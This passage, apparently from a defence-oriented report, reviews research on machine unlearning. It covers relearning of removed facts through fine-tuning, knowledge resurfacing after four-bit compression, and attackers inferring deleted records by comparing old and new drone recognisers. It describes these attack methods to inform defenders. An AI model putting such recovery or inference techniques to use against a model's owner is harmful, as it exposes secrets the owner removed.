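In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested whether unlearning methods remove information from a model's parameters. They applied the methods to a set of facts, then fine-tuned the model on some of those facts and asked it about the others. The facts were unrelated enough that knowing some didn't help anyone guess the rest. For information learned in its original training, the model regained 88 percent of the accuracy it had before unlearning. An enemy who stole the parameters and already knew part of a secret plan could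 try to recover the rest in the same way.

Compressing a model can also bring back information it was supposed to forget. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that when the unlearning method also tried to preserve models' general abilities, the models retained an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to lose. Storing each parameter in only four bits raised the figure to 83 percent. Developers often compress models this way to fit them on small computers, such as those on drones. The owner should therefore test the compressed version that will go into service as well as the original.

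More thorough unlearning methods do better. In 2025, Bruce Lee and colleagues trained a partly randomised copy of an unlearned model to imitate that model's answers. The copy resisted attempts to recover the unwanted knowledge about as well as a model retrained without it, but still needed 60 to 80 percent as much computing as retraining. The experiments used small models and did not involve military secrets.

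Even successful unlearning can reveal what the owner removed. Min Chen and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker who can query a model before and after a deletion can often identify the deleted record, sometimes more easily than from the original model alone. An enemy that has captured drones carrying both the old recogniser and its replacement can run its own maintenance photographs through each and look for unusual drops in confidence from the old model to the new one. The owner could make this comparison harder by changing other training data in the same update.

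If exposing a secret could endanger lives, the owner should retrain from a clean copy and use unlearning only as a temporary measure. The owner also needs to dispose of the old version properly. The Department of Defense lists the model's data, parameters, test results and software packages among the items to destroy, and treats destroying the encryption keys as the way to erase cloud data. The owner can't destroy a copy that an enemy has already taken, so any plan or source that copy could reveal still has to change.
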